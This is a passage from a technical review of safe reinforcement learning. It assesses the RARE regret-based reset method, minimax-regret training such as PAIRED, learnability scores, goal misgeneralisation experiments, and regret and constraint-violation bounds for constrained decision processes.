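Some of these differences are small, but RARE raised survival in eight of twelve comparisons without a penalty and in only three with it. Scherer attributes this to the baselines, which improved with the penalty and left RARE little to add. However, he trained the agents with the penalty for five million steps instead of one million, so the longer training may be the reason. In either case, a designer could get much of the benefit without storing or restoring states.

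With the car on level 1 and no penalty, RARE-ID made PPO's results much more consistent, reducing the standard deviation of the survival probability across the five runs from 0.22 to 0.06. Plain PPO was slightly better on average. Consistency matters because a developer usually deploys a single trained policy. If both methods averaged 0.8, a run one standard deviation below the average would survive 58% of episodes with plain PPO and 74% with RARE-ID.

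Five runs are very few for judging a spread, though. If the results followed a normal distribution, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. Among the twelve comparisons without a penalty, the chance of at least one such difference would then be roughly one in four. RARE also reduced the spread in several other settings, which makes a real effect more likely, but it increased it in some.

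RARE's clearest loss came with the point robot on level 2, where plain SAC survived with a probability of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.01. Both RARE variants of SAC survived considerably less often and earned lower returns. RARE-ID also did worse than plain PPO, with a much larger spread. Scherer suspects that a single bad training run pulled down the average, but then each of the three variants must have had one, and a method that occasionally produces a bad policy is itself a safety problem.

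RARE-ID's rule for choosing starting states may have contributed to its losses. Scherer used 25 archived states and one initial state. If all regrets are equal and the weights share one denominator, 14% of episodes start in the initial state while the robot does badly, but only 1% do once it does well. A robot that has nearly mastered the real task would therefore hardly practise it. RARE-PR starts half of its episodes in the initial state, so its losses must have another cause.

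In the Goal task, the robot drives to a target, and a new one appears elsewhere each time it arrives, until it crashes or 1,000 steps have passed. On level 2, touching any of ten hazard zones or ten vases ends the episode. Scherer had time for only one training run per setting and measured survival to within 0.1, so small differences mean little. With the original reward, RARE-ID was slightly ahead of PPO in all four settings with hazards, but plain SAC clearly beat both variants with the point robot on level 2.

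### Standing still

With the crash penalty added to the Goal task, RARE-ID on SAC had the highest survival probability of the SAC methods in all four settings, but every method's return was very low on level 2. Scherer warns that a robot can survive this task by staying still whenever the hazards look difficult.

The same problem makes his sparse-reward results hard to interpret. In this version, the robot earned 5 for each target, lost 2.5 for a crash and received nothing for getting closer. The first three rows of the table are his measurements for the car on level 2, and the other rows are calculated from them.

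| | Plain PPO | RARE-ID on PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 1.30 | 5.58 |
| Survival probability | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Average episode length in steps | 929 | 524 |
| Targets reached per episode | 0.34 | 1.44 |
| Crashes per 1,000 steps | 0.16 | 1.22 |
| Crashes per target reached | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The number of targets reached per episode is the return plus the crash penalties, divided by 5. RARE's agent crashed in 64% of episodes, so it reached (5.58 + 0.64 × 2.5) / 5 = 1.44 targets per episode.

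The car's survival was far worse with RARE than with plain PPO, but the plain agent survived mostly because it did very little, reaching one target in every three episodes. For each target reached, the two agents crashed about equally often. This comparison is rough because the return is accurate only to within 1, and that error alone would allow anything from about 0.3 to 1.1 crashes per target for the plain agent. RARE did help the car learn a task that plain PPO had barely begun to learn, which Scherer takes as a sign of better exploration, but there is no sign that it taught the car to drive more safely.

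With a reward of 1 per target instead of 5, all the methods had a negative average return on level 2. Scherer left these runs out of his main discussion because the agents' high survival rates came only from inaction.

All of these experiments used the return, rather than survival, as RARE's evaluation value. RARE-ID therefore sent the robot back to states where it had once earned more, even if it had done so by taking risks. Scherer suggests using the survival probability or the cost instead. The survival probability alone would have the opposite fault, because a motionless robot survives from almost any state. Its estimated regret would be close to zero everywhere, so RARE would identify no states that need more practice.

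The probability of reaching the goal avoids both faults, since standing still and crashing both count as failures. Scherer considered it unsuitable because the Circle task has no goal and the Goal task has a series of them. For the Goal task, one could still measure the probability of reaching, say, three targets without a crash.

Scherer also ignored survival when choosing policies for the final test. Scherer saved each agent every 50,000 steps and tested the version with the highest return during training. For RARE, that return includes episodes from restored states, so it can peak when the agent isn't performing best from the real initial state. RARE's evaluation stages offered a better measure, because they took place at the same interval and measured the return from the real initial state.

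### Crashes during training

In many tests, RARE agents crashed no more often during training than the others, although Scherer had expected them to crash more because they start so many episodes in dangerous places. On level 2 of the Circle task without a penalty, RARE-ID crashed less often than plain PPO with both robots. In the Goal task with the original reward, it crashed less often in three of the four settings with hazards. Scherer suggests that agents which meet dangerous states early also learn early how to handle them.

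With the crash penalty in the Circle task, RARE-ID crashed more often than plain PPO in all four settings, as expected. This would fit his explanation if the penalty teaches the plain agent what RARE-ID learns from starting in dangerous places, so that those starts add crashes without any advantage. The comparisons with SAC show no consistent pattern.

The crash counts come from the training environments, so they appear to leave out the evaluation stages. Each stage simulated at least ten episodes from each of 26 states. In the Goal task, that can take up to 260,000 steps, compared with 50,000 training steps between stages. Crashes in those episodes would damage a physical robot just as much as crashes in training. As in the 2024 experiments, the extra simulation did not count towards the training budget.

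### Related results since then

As of October 2026, no researchers outside Saarland University appear to have published a test of RARE. The closest recent work is *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026), which applies a similar idea to AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. The modified program stores positions with high estimated regret and restarts games from them. The average regret of these positions fell between when they entered the store and when they left it, from 0.655 to 0.296 in Go, from 0.828 to 0.638 in Othello and from 0.848 to 0.657 in Hex.

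The paper attributes the drop in regret to repeated practice, but part of it would probably have occurred anyway. Positions are stored because their measured regret is high, and some of those measurements are high by chance, so later ones will tend to be lower. The program also improves through all its other games. Comparing the stored positions with positions of equally high regret that the program never replays would isolate the effect of practice. The result makes it more plausible that restarting from high-regret states helps an agent correct its mistakes, but it isn't evidence about safety, because losing a board game does no harm.

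## Training against the worst-case regret

RARE shifts training towards states with high estimated regret, but it sets no limit on the regret that may remain in any one state. A stronger aim is to find the policy whose largest regret over all situations is as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\, \max_{\theta}\, \text{Regret}(\pi, \theta)$$

Here θ is a situation, which can be a starting state or a whole map with its walls and goal, and Regret(π, θ) is the policy's per-state regret when it starts there. This rule, minimax regret, goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced PAIRED, a method for training neural networks based on this rule.

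### Three rules that pick three policies

If the agent can see everything that matters about its situation, a single policy can be optimal in every situation, and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. The choice of rule matters when one policy has to serve situations it cannot tell apart, or when training stops before the policy is optimal. Suppose a car cannot sense whether the road is dry, wet or icy. The table shows the success rates of three ways of driving, in percent, and treats the best entry in each column as the best achievable.

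| Policy | Dry | Wet | Icy | Average | Worst score | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 90 | 10 | 66.7 | 10 | 30 |
| Moderate | 80 | 70 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Cautious | 50 | 50 | 40 | 46.7 | 40 | 50 |

Fast driving has the lowest average loss. Cautious driving has the highest worst-case score, but it gives up half of all dry-road successes to get it. Moderate driving has the smallest worst-case regret because it is never more than 20 points behind the best policy for the road.

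Maximising the worst score can't distinguish between policies if they all get the lowest possible score in some situation. If a blocked road were added to the table, for example, every policy would have a worst score of 0. Every policy's regret on the blocked road would also be 0, so minimax regret would still select moderate driving.

A high average score can hide failures. In an example by Dennis and colleagues, one policy scores 75 in each of five situations, while five others each score 100 in four situations and 0 in the remaining one. The uneven policies have a higher average, 80, but their worst-case regret is 100, compared with 25 for the steady policy.

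However, a small worst-case regret doesn't make a policy safe. The moderate driver still fails in 70% of icy drives, and its regret there is only 10 because no policy can do much better. The rule also ignores how likely each situation is. If the road were icy once in 10,000 drives, many people would accept the fast policy.

### Why equilibrium limits the regret everywhere

Minimax regret can be written as a game between a learner, which picks a policy π, and a chooser, which picks a probability distribution Λ over situations. The chooser wins the expected regret G(π, Λ) and the learner loses the same amount. At an equilibrium (π\*, Λ\*), neither player can do better by changing only its own choice.

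The chooser cannot gain by always playing a single situation θ, so

$$\text{Regret}(\pi^*, \theta) \le G(\pi^*, \Lambda^*) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

The learner cannot gain by switching to another policy π, and an average is never larger than the maximum, so

$$G(\pi^*, \Lambda^*) \le G(\pi, \Lambda^*) \le \max_{\theta'} \text{Regret}(\pi, \theta') \quad \text{for every } \pi$$

Together, these lines imply that the learner's regret in every situation, including those the chooser never plays, is at most the worst-case regret of any other policy.

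In the road example, the two players would keep switching if each could only pick one row or column. The chooser picks the dry road against moderate driving, so the learner switches to fast driving, which is best there. The chooser then picks ice, where cautious driving is best, and returns to the dry road once the learner drives cautiously. The game reaches an equilibrium only if both players mix their choices. The learner drives fast in a quarter of drives and moderately in the rest, and the chooser picks dry and icy roads equally often. The expected regret is then 15 on all three roads, which is lower than the worst-case regret of any single row in the table.

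### PAIRED

Choosing situations by their regret requires knowing the best achievable score, which researchers usually don't know. PAIRED uses a second agent's score instead. The agent that will be deployed is the protagonist, the second agent is the antagonist, and a third network, the adversary, builds the situations. In the maze experiments, the adversary places the agent, the goal and up to 50 walls on a grid. Both agents then attempt the maze several times, and the estimated regret is the antagonist's best result minus the protagonist's average. The adversary and the antagonist both receive this estimate as their reward.

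The adversary gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents fail. It gets the most reward for the easiest maze that the protagonist cannot yet solve, since the antagonist gets a higher reward for finishing quickly. The mazes therefore become harder as the protagonist improves.

Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on hand-designed mazes, with ten attempts for each of five training runs. Agents trained with PAIRED solved 40% of attempts in a labyrinth and 18% in the hardest maze. Agents trained against an adversary that simply minimised their score solved 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither. This is good evidence that regret produces more useful training mazes than the alternatives. But PAIRED's agents still failed most attempts in both mazes, so they are far from achieving low regret in every maze.

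### What the guarantee needs

The theorem behind PAIRED assumes that all three networks have reached an equilibrium, and that the antagonist and the adversary could not do better even by changing their strategies together. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that several agents learning at once may never converge. Without the second assumption, they can prove only that the protagonist scores at least as well as the antagonist in every situation. If the antagonist never learned to drive through a narrow gap, the protagonist may crash there too.

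*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the learner's choice is within ε of its best response and the chooser's is within δ, the worst regret is at most ε + δ above the minimum. If every regret estimate is off by at most e, the situation with the highest estimate has a true regret at most 2e below the maximum. RARE's estimates have no such error bound. For an isolated state, the estimate can be zero while the true regret is 0.8.

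RARE also distributes its training starts differently from the chooser in the game. Suppose that 150 archived states have no regret and one has a regret of 0.8. The game's chooser would start every episode in the state with regret. RARE-ID adds 0.2 to every estimate, so even if the estimates are correct, that state gets 1.0/31, or about 3%, of the archived starts. If training then reduces the average regret over these starts to ε, the regret in a state with a share α of them can still be as large as ε/α. With an average of 0.01, that is 0.31. If the state's estimated regret is zero, its share drops to 0.7% and the limit rises to 1.5, which rules nothing out because regret in probability of success cannot exceed 1.

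### Do the estimates track regret?

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of common regret estimates. They trained a simulated robot to reach a goal on random maps, giving it laser distance readings, the direction of the goal, and its forward and turning speeds. They then collected 2,500 maps on which the robot's success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and calculated two regret estimates for each map, MaxMC (which is related to RARE's estimate) and positive value loss.

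In a task without randomness, the regret on a solvable map should fall as the success rate rises, but the MaxMC estimate rose slightly. The positive value loss was so noisy that maps the robot had already mastered often scored as highly as useful ones. Training methods built on these estimates therefore stored mostly easy maps, on which the robot already succeeded in 84% to 97% of attempts, averaged over training. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the robot's value network is the cause, because it predicts poorly when the robot sees only a small part of the map. RARE avoids this fault by using measured values.

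Their alternative drops regret and looks for maps that the agent solves only sometimes. If the success rate on a map is p, its "learnability" is

$$p(1 - p)$$

In the score p(1 − p), p is the chance of a success to learn from, and 1 − p is the room for improvement. The score is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, and zero when it always or never succeeds. On the robot task, after every 50 training updates, the method runs the agent on 5,000 random maps and then trains it on the 100 with the highest scores.

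To compare the methods, Rutherford and colleagues ran each agent on 10,000 random solvable maps, then retested it on the maps where it did worst, so that bad luck in the first round would not count. Averaged over all the maps, the methods performed about equally well. But on each agent's worst maps, sampling by learnability was clearly better than the regret-based methods, even though those methods had about as much computing time or more.

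The only other method that matched it was an idealised one that chose only from solvable maps and preferred those with the lowest success rate, which approximates choosing by true regret. The same preference performed badly when unsolvable maps were included. True regret is therefore a good guide to training, and the problem lies in the common estimates of it.

Learnability would not be a good replacement for RARE's estimate on slippery roads. The table compares the two for four states, assuming that earlier stages have measured each state and that none shares a record with a neighbouring state. The record for the partly forgotten bend is 0.9.

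| State | Success rate now | Best achievable | True regret | RARE's estimate | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy alley | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Bend, still improving | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Bend, partly forgotten | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Gap, never passed | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Learnability is high at the bend, where the agent is still improving, while RARE's estimate misses it. But learnability is highest in the icy alley, where practice is useless, because the score doesn't separate failures caused by the policy from failures caused by chance. Rutherford and colleagues therefore limit their method to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure. Neither score identifies the gap that the agent has never passed.

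*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts learnability because of these findings, while *TRACED* (2025) keeps regret as the target but adds information about the environment's transitions to the estimate. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), Mead, Lacerda and colleagues agree that current regret estimates fail to identify challenging situations, and report that a new one, Maximised Negative Advantage, performs better. Three of these researchers also worked on *No Regrets*, so which score to use is still unsettled even within one group.

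### Regret that practice cannot reduce

Exact regret can also mislead the chooser. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent in a T-shaped corridor that must turn left or right without knowing which side holds the goal. The correct side gives a reward of 1 and the wrong side −1. The agent can only guess, so it averages 0, while an agent that knew the answer would get 1. The regret therefore stays at 1 however long the agent practises.

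If the chooser can also pick ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0, it will still pick only corridors, because the regret in a maze is at most 0.9. The agent could fail in every maze and still satisfy minimax regret, since the theorem guarantees only that regret is at most 1 everywhere. Beukman and colleagues call this problem regret stagnation.

Their remedy is to play the game repeatedly. Once the first game has settled, they fix the agent's behaviour for everything it can observe in the corridors and start a new game over the remaining situations. They prove that each round leaves regret unchanged in the earlier situations and never increases the worst regret in the others. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, kept learning in experiments where standard training against the worst regret stalled. They present it as a proof of concept and concede that repeating the game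 until it has covered every situation is infeasible in practice.

Racetrack doesn't have this problem, because the car's position and speed are all the information the policy needs. A robot that observes only part of its surroundings could have it. RARE's constant of 0.2 gives some protection, because it keeps every state's share of training above zero.

### Learning the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran experiments on a different failure, goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Their main example is a mouse that earns a reward for finding cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese is almost always in the top-left corner. A mouse that learns to run to that corner earns nearly the full reward, and the mistake shows only when the cheese is somewhere else.

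Ordinary training can leave this mistake in place for the same reason that a low average regret can hide a high regret in one state. If the return lies between 0 and 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the training mazes, ignoring the cheese costs at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average may therefore end with a mouse that only knows the corner. A policy within 0.01 of the smallest worst regret cannot have this fault, because it loses at most 0.01 in any maze. (This assumes that the mouse sees the whole maze. If it doesn't, the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on how much regret is unavoidable.)

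Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds. In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the mouse may learn to look for the dish instead of the cheese. In the third, the mouse needs keys to open chests. Keys are scarce in most training mazes but plentiful in the test, so a mouse that has learned to value keys for their own sake wastes time collecting them. The share of training mazes that reveal such a mistake ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

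They compared training on random mazes with two regret-based methods. One replays the stored mazes with the highest regret, and the other, ACCEL, also adds slightly changed copies of those mazes. Each method used either the exact regret, which a separate program calculated by solving the maze, or the best return so far in that maze minus the current average, which is very similar to RARE's estimate.

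With random mazes, the mouse learned the wrong goal in the corner and key tasks unless about 10% of the mazes revealed the mistake. In the dish task, about 1% was enough. All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner task at 1%, and some at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero, down to 1 maze in 100,000. As intended, using regret made the very rare mazes that revealed the mistake a large part of the training. Runs in the two cheese tasks took longer, about 80 minutes instead of 40.

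The results were much worse when the program had to estimate the regret. In the key task, ACCEL with the estimate did worse than training on random mazes. High returns are hard to reach by chance in the mazes that reveal the mistake, so the best recorded return there stayed low, and so did the estimated regret. RARE's record has the same weakness.

Even in the easier tasks, maps of the mouse's performance by cheese position showed that some trained agents did poorly at certain positions. Every regret-based method except ACCEL with exact regret also failed when too small a share of the training mazes revealed the mistake. When no training maze revealed it, the regret-based methods could correct the mistake only if the changes to stored mazes were allowed to move the cheese. RARE's archive has a similar limit, because it contains only states that the agent has already visited.

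Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the rare mazes, but designers are most likely to make mistakes in situations they seldom think about. If the reward is wrong there, regret measures how far the agent falls short of the wrong goal, and a chooser that picks high-regret mazes will train the agent to pursue that goal more reliably.

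## Regret bounds under a safety limit

Training to minimize worst-case regret can produce a policy that comes close to the optimum everywhere, but it does not limit crashes. In the icy alley, a policy with zero regret still fails half the time. To guarantee safety as well as performance, theorists state the safety limit separately from the reward and prove a bound for each.

### A limit on expected cost

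The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process. It gives every step a cost as well as a reward and sets a limit τ on the expected total cost of an episode. The agent has to solve

$$\max_\pi V_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi) \le \tau$$

where $V_r(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total reward per episode and $V_c(\pi)$ its expected total cost. If a crash costs 1 and ends the episode, and nothing else has a cost, then $V_c$ is the probability of a crash. A limit of τ = 0.2 then allows one crash in five episodes on average.

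Cumulative regret is still a sum over all episodes, but it now compares the learner with π\*, the best policy that respects the limit. As in the drug-treatment example, a bound on this sum doesn't guarantee safety. If each episode's reward is between 0 and 1 and the regret over K episodes is at most √K, the learner can still get no reward in 100 of 10,000 episodes. Some crashes don't add to the regret at all, because a reckless driving policy may earn more than π\*, which has to respect the limit. The reckless policy's term in the sum is then negative, which lowers the regret.

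Algorithms for this problem therefore bound the constraint violation as well. There are two ways to add it up over a learning run:

$$\left( \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( V_c(\pi_k) - \tau \right) \right)_{+} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( V_c(\pi_k) - \tau \right)_{+}$$

The plus sign means that negative numbers count as zero. In the left-hand formula, safe episodes can cancel dangerous ones. Suppose the limit is 0.2. A learner drives one episode with a policy that crashes with probability 0.9, then seven with a policy that crashes with probability 0.1. The first episode exceeds the limit by 0.7 and each of the others is 0.1 below it, so the left-hand total is zero. The right-hand total is 0.7. The right-hand formula is the better measure because later safe episodes don't undo the harm from an earlier crash.

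### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

Until 2021, most algorithms with proven bounds let both the regret and the violation grow with √K. One earlier algorithm, C-UCRL, had no violation, but it required all the transition probabilities in advance and its regret grew faster than √K. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues) then achieved regret of order √K with no violation and unknown transition probabilities. Its algorithm, OptPess-LP, needs a baseline policy that is strictly safe, meaning its expected cost $c_0$ is below τ. The main version also requires the value of $c_0$, but an extension does not.

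Before each episode, OptPess-LP estimates the average reward, the average cost and the probabilities of the next states for every state and action at every step of the episode. Each estimate has a confidence radius of

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{Z}{N}}$$

where N is the number of earlier visits and Z is a logarithmic term. Four times as many visits halve the radius. The algorithm then raises every reward estimate by a multiple of β, and it raises every cost estimate by (1 + HS)β, where H is the length of an episode and S the number of states. The factor HS is there because a mistake about where a step leads can affect the cost of all the later steps.

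While the raised cost of the baseline policy is at or above the midpoint between $c_0$ and τ, the learner follows the baseline. After that, it picks the policy with the highest raised reward among those whose raised cost is at most τ. The raised rewards favor roads the learner has seldom tried, but the raised costs rule them out until it has enough data. If the learner were also pessimistic about rewards, it would have no incentive to leave the roads it knows.

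The algorithm can choose among the infinitely many possible policies by solving a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly. The variables are the probabilities that the agent is in a given state at a given step and takes a given action. The expected reward and the expected cost are weighted sums of these probabilities. Equations ensure that the probability of being in a state equals the probability of arriving there from the previous step. The program has about S × A × H variables, where A is the number of actions. For the Maze map that would be 155,136 × 9 × 100, or about 140 million, and the algorithm solves a new program before every episode.

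### Why slack matters

The slack is the gap τ − $c_0$ between the limit and the baseline's cost. It determines how much risk the learner can take while it is still uncertain.

Suppose that the baseline costs 0.1 and earns 0.4, and that the limit is 0.2. Another policy earns 0.8, but on present evidence it may cost as much as 0.5. The learner can't use it all the time, but it can toss a weighted coin before each episode and use it in a share λ of them. The expected cost is then at most 0.1(1 − λ) + 0.5λ, which stays within the limit if λ is at most 25%. The expected reward rises from 0.4 to 0.5. In general, with an upper estimate u, the largest allowed share is

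$$\lambda = \frac{\tau - c_0}{u - c_0}$$

The table shows how the share grows as the estimate falls. The last column repeats the calculation for a baseline that costs 0.19.

| Upper estimate of the better policy's cost | Largest share | Expected reward | Largest share if the baseline costs 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.50 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 0.60 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.67 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 0.80 | 100% |

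With little slack, the learner can hardly use the better policy until its estimate is almost exact. It also collects data about that policy more slowly.

The same calculation explains the form of the regret bound. Suppose the better policy's true cost is 0.2 and the upper estimate is 0.2 + w. The learner then uses the baseline in a share w/(τ − $c_0$ + w) of episodes and loses 0.4 in each. For small w, the average loss per episode is about 0.4w/(τ − $c_0$). Since w shrinks roughly as 1/√k, and the sum of 1/√k over K episodes is about 2√K, the total loss grows in proportion to √K divided by the slack, τ − $c_0$.

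Liu and colleagues use a mixture of this kind in their proof. They raise the reward estimates far enough to make up for the reward lost by mixing in the baseline. Their theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the learner uses respects the limit, and the regret grows, up to logarithmic factors and terms that don't depend on K, in proportion to

$$\frac{H^3}{\tau - c_0}\sqrt{S^3 A K}$$

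A learner can have zero violation and still crash. With τ = 0.2, it could crash 2,000 times in 10,000 episodes without exceeding the limit. In the first row of the table, the learner spends a quarter of its episodes on a policy that may crash half the time, and the limit holds only on average over the coin toss.

A designer can set a stricter limit τ, but the slack τ − $c_0$ can't exceed τ because costs can't be negative. Lowering τ from 0.2 to 0.001 therefore raises the factor 1/(τ − $c_0$) to at least 1,000, even with a perfect baseline. As a result, the regret guarantees are weakest for tasks in which a crash must be very rare, where they are needed most.

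### Without a known safe policy

Liu and colleagues have a second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, for cases in which the learner knows that a policy with cost $c_0$ exists but not which policy it is. It treats safety as a matter of price. The learner maximises the reward minus a price times the cost, and after each episode it updates the price λ:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \left( \lambda + \hat{V}_c + \epsilon_k - \tau \right)_{+}$$

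Here $\hat{V}_c$ is the estimated cost of the policy the algorithm has just used, and $\epsilon_k$ is a safety margin that shrinks over time. (This λ is unrelated to the share in the coin toss.) With a limit of 0.2 and a margin of 0.05, an estimated cost of 0.4 raises λ by 0.25, and one of 0.1 lowers it by 0.05. Because of the margin, λ starts to rise before the estimated cost reaches the limit.

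The learner calculates the best policy by working backwards from the last step of the episode, which is much faster than solving a linear program. The regret bound is of the same order as before, and the total violation stays below a constant however long the learner continues.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, though. It uses the left-hand formula for the violation, so safe episodes can cancel dangerous ones. The constant can also be huge. The margin must first shrink to half the slack, which takes on the order of

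$$\frac{H^4 S^3 A}{(\tau - c_0)^2}$$

episodes, and the proof allows the largest possible violation in each of them. For a toy problem with 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps per episode and a slack of 0.1, that is about 2 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm violates the limit in its initial episodes.

### A limit at every step

Costs can also cancel within an episode. A robot that spends most of an episode far from any obstacle can stay within an expected total even if it passes through a dangerous spot once. Xiong, Du and Huang, in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, therefore applied the limit to every step in 2023. In their model each state has an unknown cost c(s) between 0 and 1, and the total violation is

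$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \left( c(s_h^k) - \tau \right)_{+}$$

where $s_h^k$ is the state at step h of episode k. An allowed policy must have no chance at all of entering a state whose cost exceeds τ.

The learner must also avoid safe states from which it may be unable to avoid an unsafe one, such as a car at speed 5 with a wall eight cells ahead. The algorithm, SUCBVI, finds these states by working backwards from a list of those it considers unsafe. For each earlier step, it adds every state in which all actions could lead to a listed state. The learner then chooses only among actions that cannot lead to a listed state, as long as there are any.

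SUCBVI needs no baseline policy or known safe actions. It assumes only that the starting state is not on the true list. Without prior knowledge, it can't avoid violations altogether, so unlike OptPess-LP, it is optimistic about costs. It treats every state as safe until the data suggest otherwise and assumes that an action leads only to the states already observed to follow it, so the agent discovers each danger by encountering it.

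With T = HK steps in total, the regret is of order √(H²SAT), or √(H³SAT) according to the abstract, and the violation is of order

$$\sqrt{ST} + S^2 A H^2$$

up to logarithmic factors. The second term covers surprises. Each time an action leads somewhere new, the agent may spend the rest of the episode in unsafe states. This can happen at most once for each combination of state, action, step and next state. With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, the second term is 4 million, and √(ST) catches up with it only after 160 billion steps. The estimate is very cautious because it assumes that every action can lead to every state. On a grid where each action has at most three possible outcomes, the same argument gives 120,000.

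Xiong and colleagues also proved that the term √(ST) is unavoidable for any algorithm that keeps its regret reasonably low on every problem. If a state's cost exceeds the limit by Δ, a learner with noisy measurements needs about 1/Δ² visits to detect the excess. Each visit adds a violation of Δ, so the violations at that state total about 1/Δ. With S states and T steps, the worst case is a Δ of about √(S/T), which is just too small to detect in T/S visits. The violations across all states then add up to about √(ST). The same reasoning gives a total that does not grow with T if every unsafe state exceeds the limit by a clear margin, which Xiong and colleagues also proved.

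A second lower bound shows that safety can slow learning. On some sets of problems, an unconstrained learner achieves regret of order $T^{1/4}$, but any learner that keeps its violation to order $\sqrt{T}$ has regret of at least order $\sqrt{T}$ on at least one problem in the set. After a million steps, these regrets are about 32 and 1,000, ignoring constants.

In the experiments, SUCBVI's reward converged to the best that a policy can earn without ever entering an unsafe state. UCBVI, the unconstrained algorithm it builds on, converged to a higher reward by ignoring safety. OptPess and two other algorithms for constrained decision processes settled on policies with a low expected violation. These results show that limiting expected violation leads to different behaviour from imposing a limit on every step, but they aren't a fair test of the other algorithms, which were not designed for limits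 on every step.

Xiong and colleagues adapted the method to exploration without rewards, in which the agent explores the environment and receives the reward function only afterwards. The resulting policy is within ε of the best safe policy, and its expected violation is at most ε. This extends the guarantee from the training period to the finished policy.

On a slippery road, however, a limit at every step can rule out driving. Any number of accelerations on Racetrack can fail in a row, so a moving car always has some chance of coasting straight into the next wall. Unless a straight line leads to the goal, the only policy with no chance of crashing barely moves from the starting line. An expected-cost limit can still permit a driver who crashes once in a thousand drives and exclude one who crashes every other time. Limits at every step are better suited to tasks in which a careful agent can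 be certain of avoiding accidents, such as steering a slow robot with reliable brakes.

### Safe from the first step

Even a few early violations may be too many for a power grid or a physical robot. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) requires every transition to be safe from the first episode, with high probability. Its algorithm, LSVI-NEW, also works backwards from dangerous states, but it uses pessimistic cost estimates and permits an action only if all the states it could lead to are safe.

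This takes much more prior knowledge:

- The learner knows a safe set of routes to start with, including how close they come to the limit.
- For every action, it knows which states could follow, though not how likely each one is.
- Transition probabilities and costs are linear functions of d known features.
- The available actions form a continuous range that includes everything between the known safe action and any other. (Mathematicians call such a set star convex.)
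- Similar actions lead to similar rewards and similar later states.

Shi and colleagues argue that these conditions are necessary because a learner that doesn't know the possible next states must either avoid an action that might be the best one or risk an unsafe state. The fourth condition lets the learner approach the limit gradually, for example by turning a steering wheel one degree further each time. Racetrack has only nine accelerations, with no intermediate values. Xiong and colleagues point out that the method therefore can't be applied to problems with a plain table of states and actions, so neither result covers the other's case.

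The regret of LSVI-NEW is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

$$\frac{d H^3 \sqrt{dK}}{\Delta_c}$$

where $\Delta_c$ is the slack of the known safe routes, minus an allowance for the different states that one action can lead to. The number of states doesn't appear, and it may even be infinite. Shi and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough run, any safe algorithm can lose at least

$$\frac{H}{24\,\Delta_c^2}$$

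With 100 steps per episode and $\Delta_c$ = 0.01, that is about 41,700, equal to the regret from 417 episodes in which the agent earns nothing and the best safe policy earns the maximum. Some dependence on slack therefore comes from the problem itself, not from a flaw in the algorithm or its proof.

Linear control also has infinitely many states. The next state is a fixed linear function of the current state and the control signal, plus noise, which describes many machines well near their normal operating point. For learners that have to keep such a system within a safe range, work from 2024 gave regret bounds of order $T^{2/3}$, and work from 2025 gave bounds of order $\sqrt{T}$. Over a million steps, again ignoring constants, these come to 10,000 and 1,000, or an average loss per step of 0.01 and 0.001. Such bounds depend on the system being linear, so they don't apply to a skidding car,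 for example.

### Reaching a goal while avoiding danger

Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2026), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problems with Entropy Regularization*, study a problem closer to Racetrack. The agent has to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost, and the probability of entering an unsafe state on the way must be at most p. Unlike in their earlier work, an unsafe state doesn't have to end the episode. For example, a robot can briefly leave the permitted area and return, but leaving still counts against the limit.

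Their first algorithm, pSRL, resembles OptPess-LP. It solves a linear program with optimistic costs and a pessimistic estimate of the danger, and it falls back on a baseline policy whenever the program has no solution. The learner constructs this baseline from one known safe action in each state next to an unsafe one. The probability that such an action leads to an unsafe state must be at most p/$T_{\max}$, where $T_{\max}$ is the maximum episode length. For p = 0.1 and $T_{\max}$ = 100, this limit is one in a thousand. A car that enters an icy bend too fast has no such action, so the method would not apply to the states that RARE prioritizes for training.

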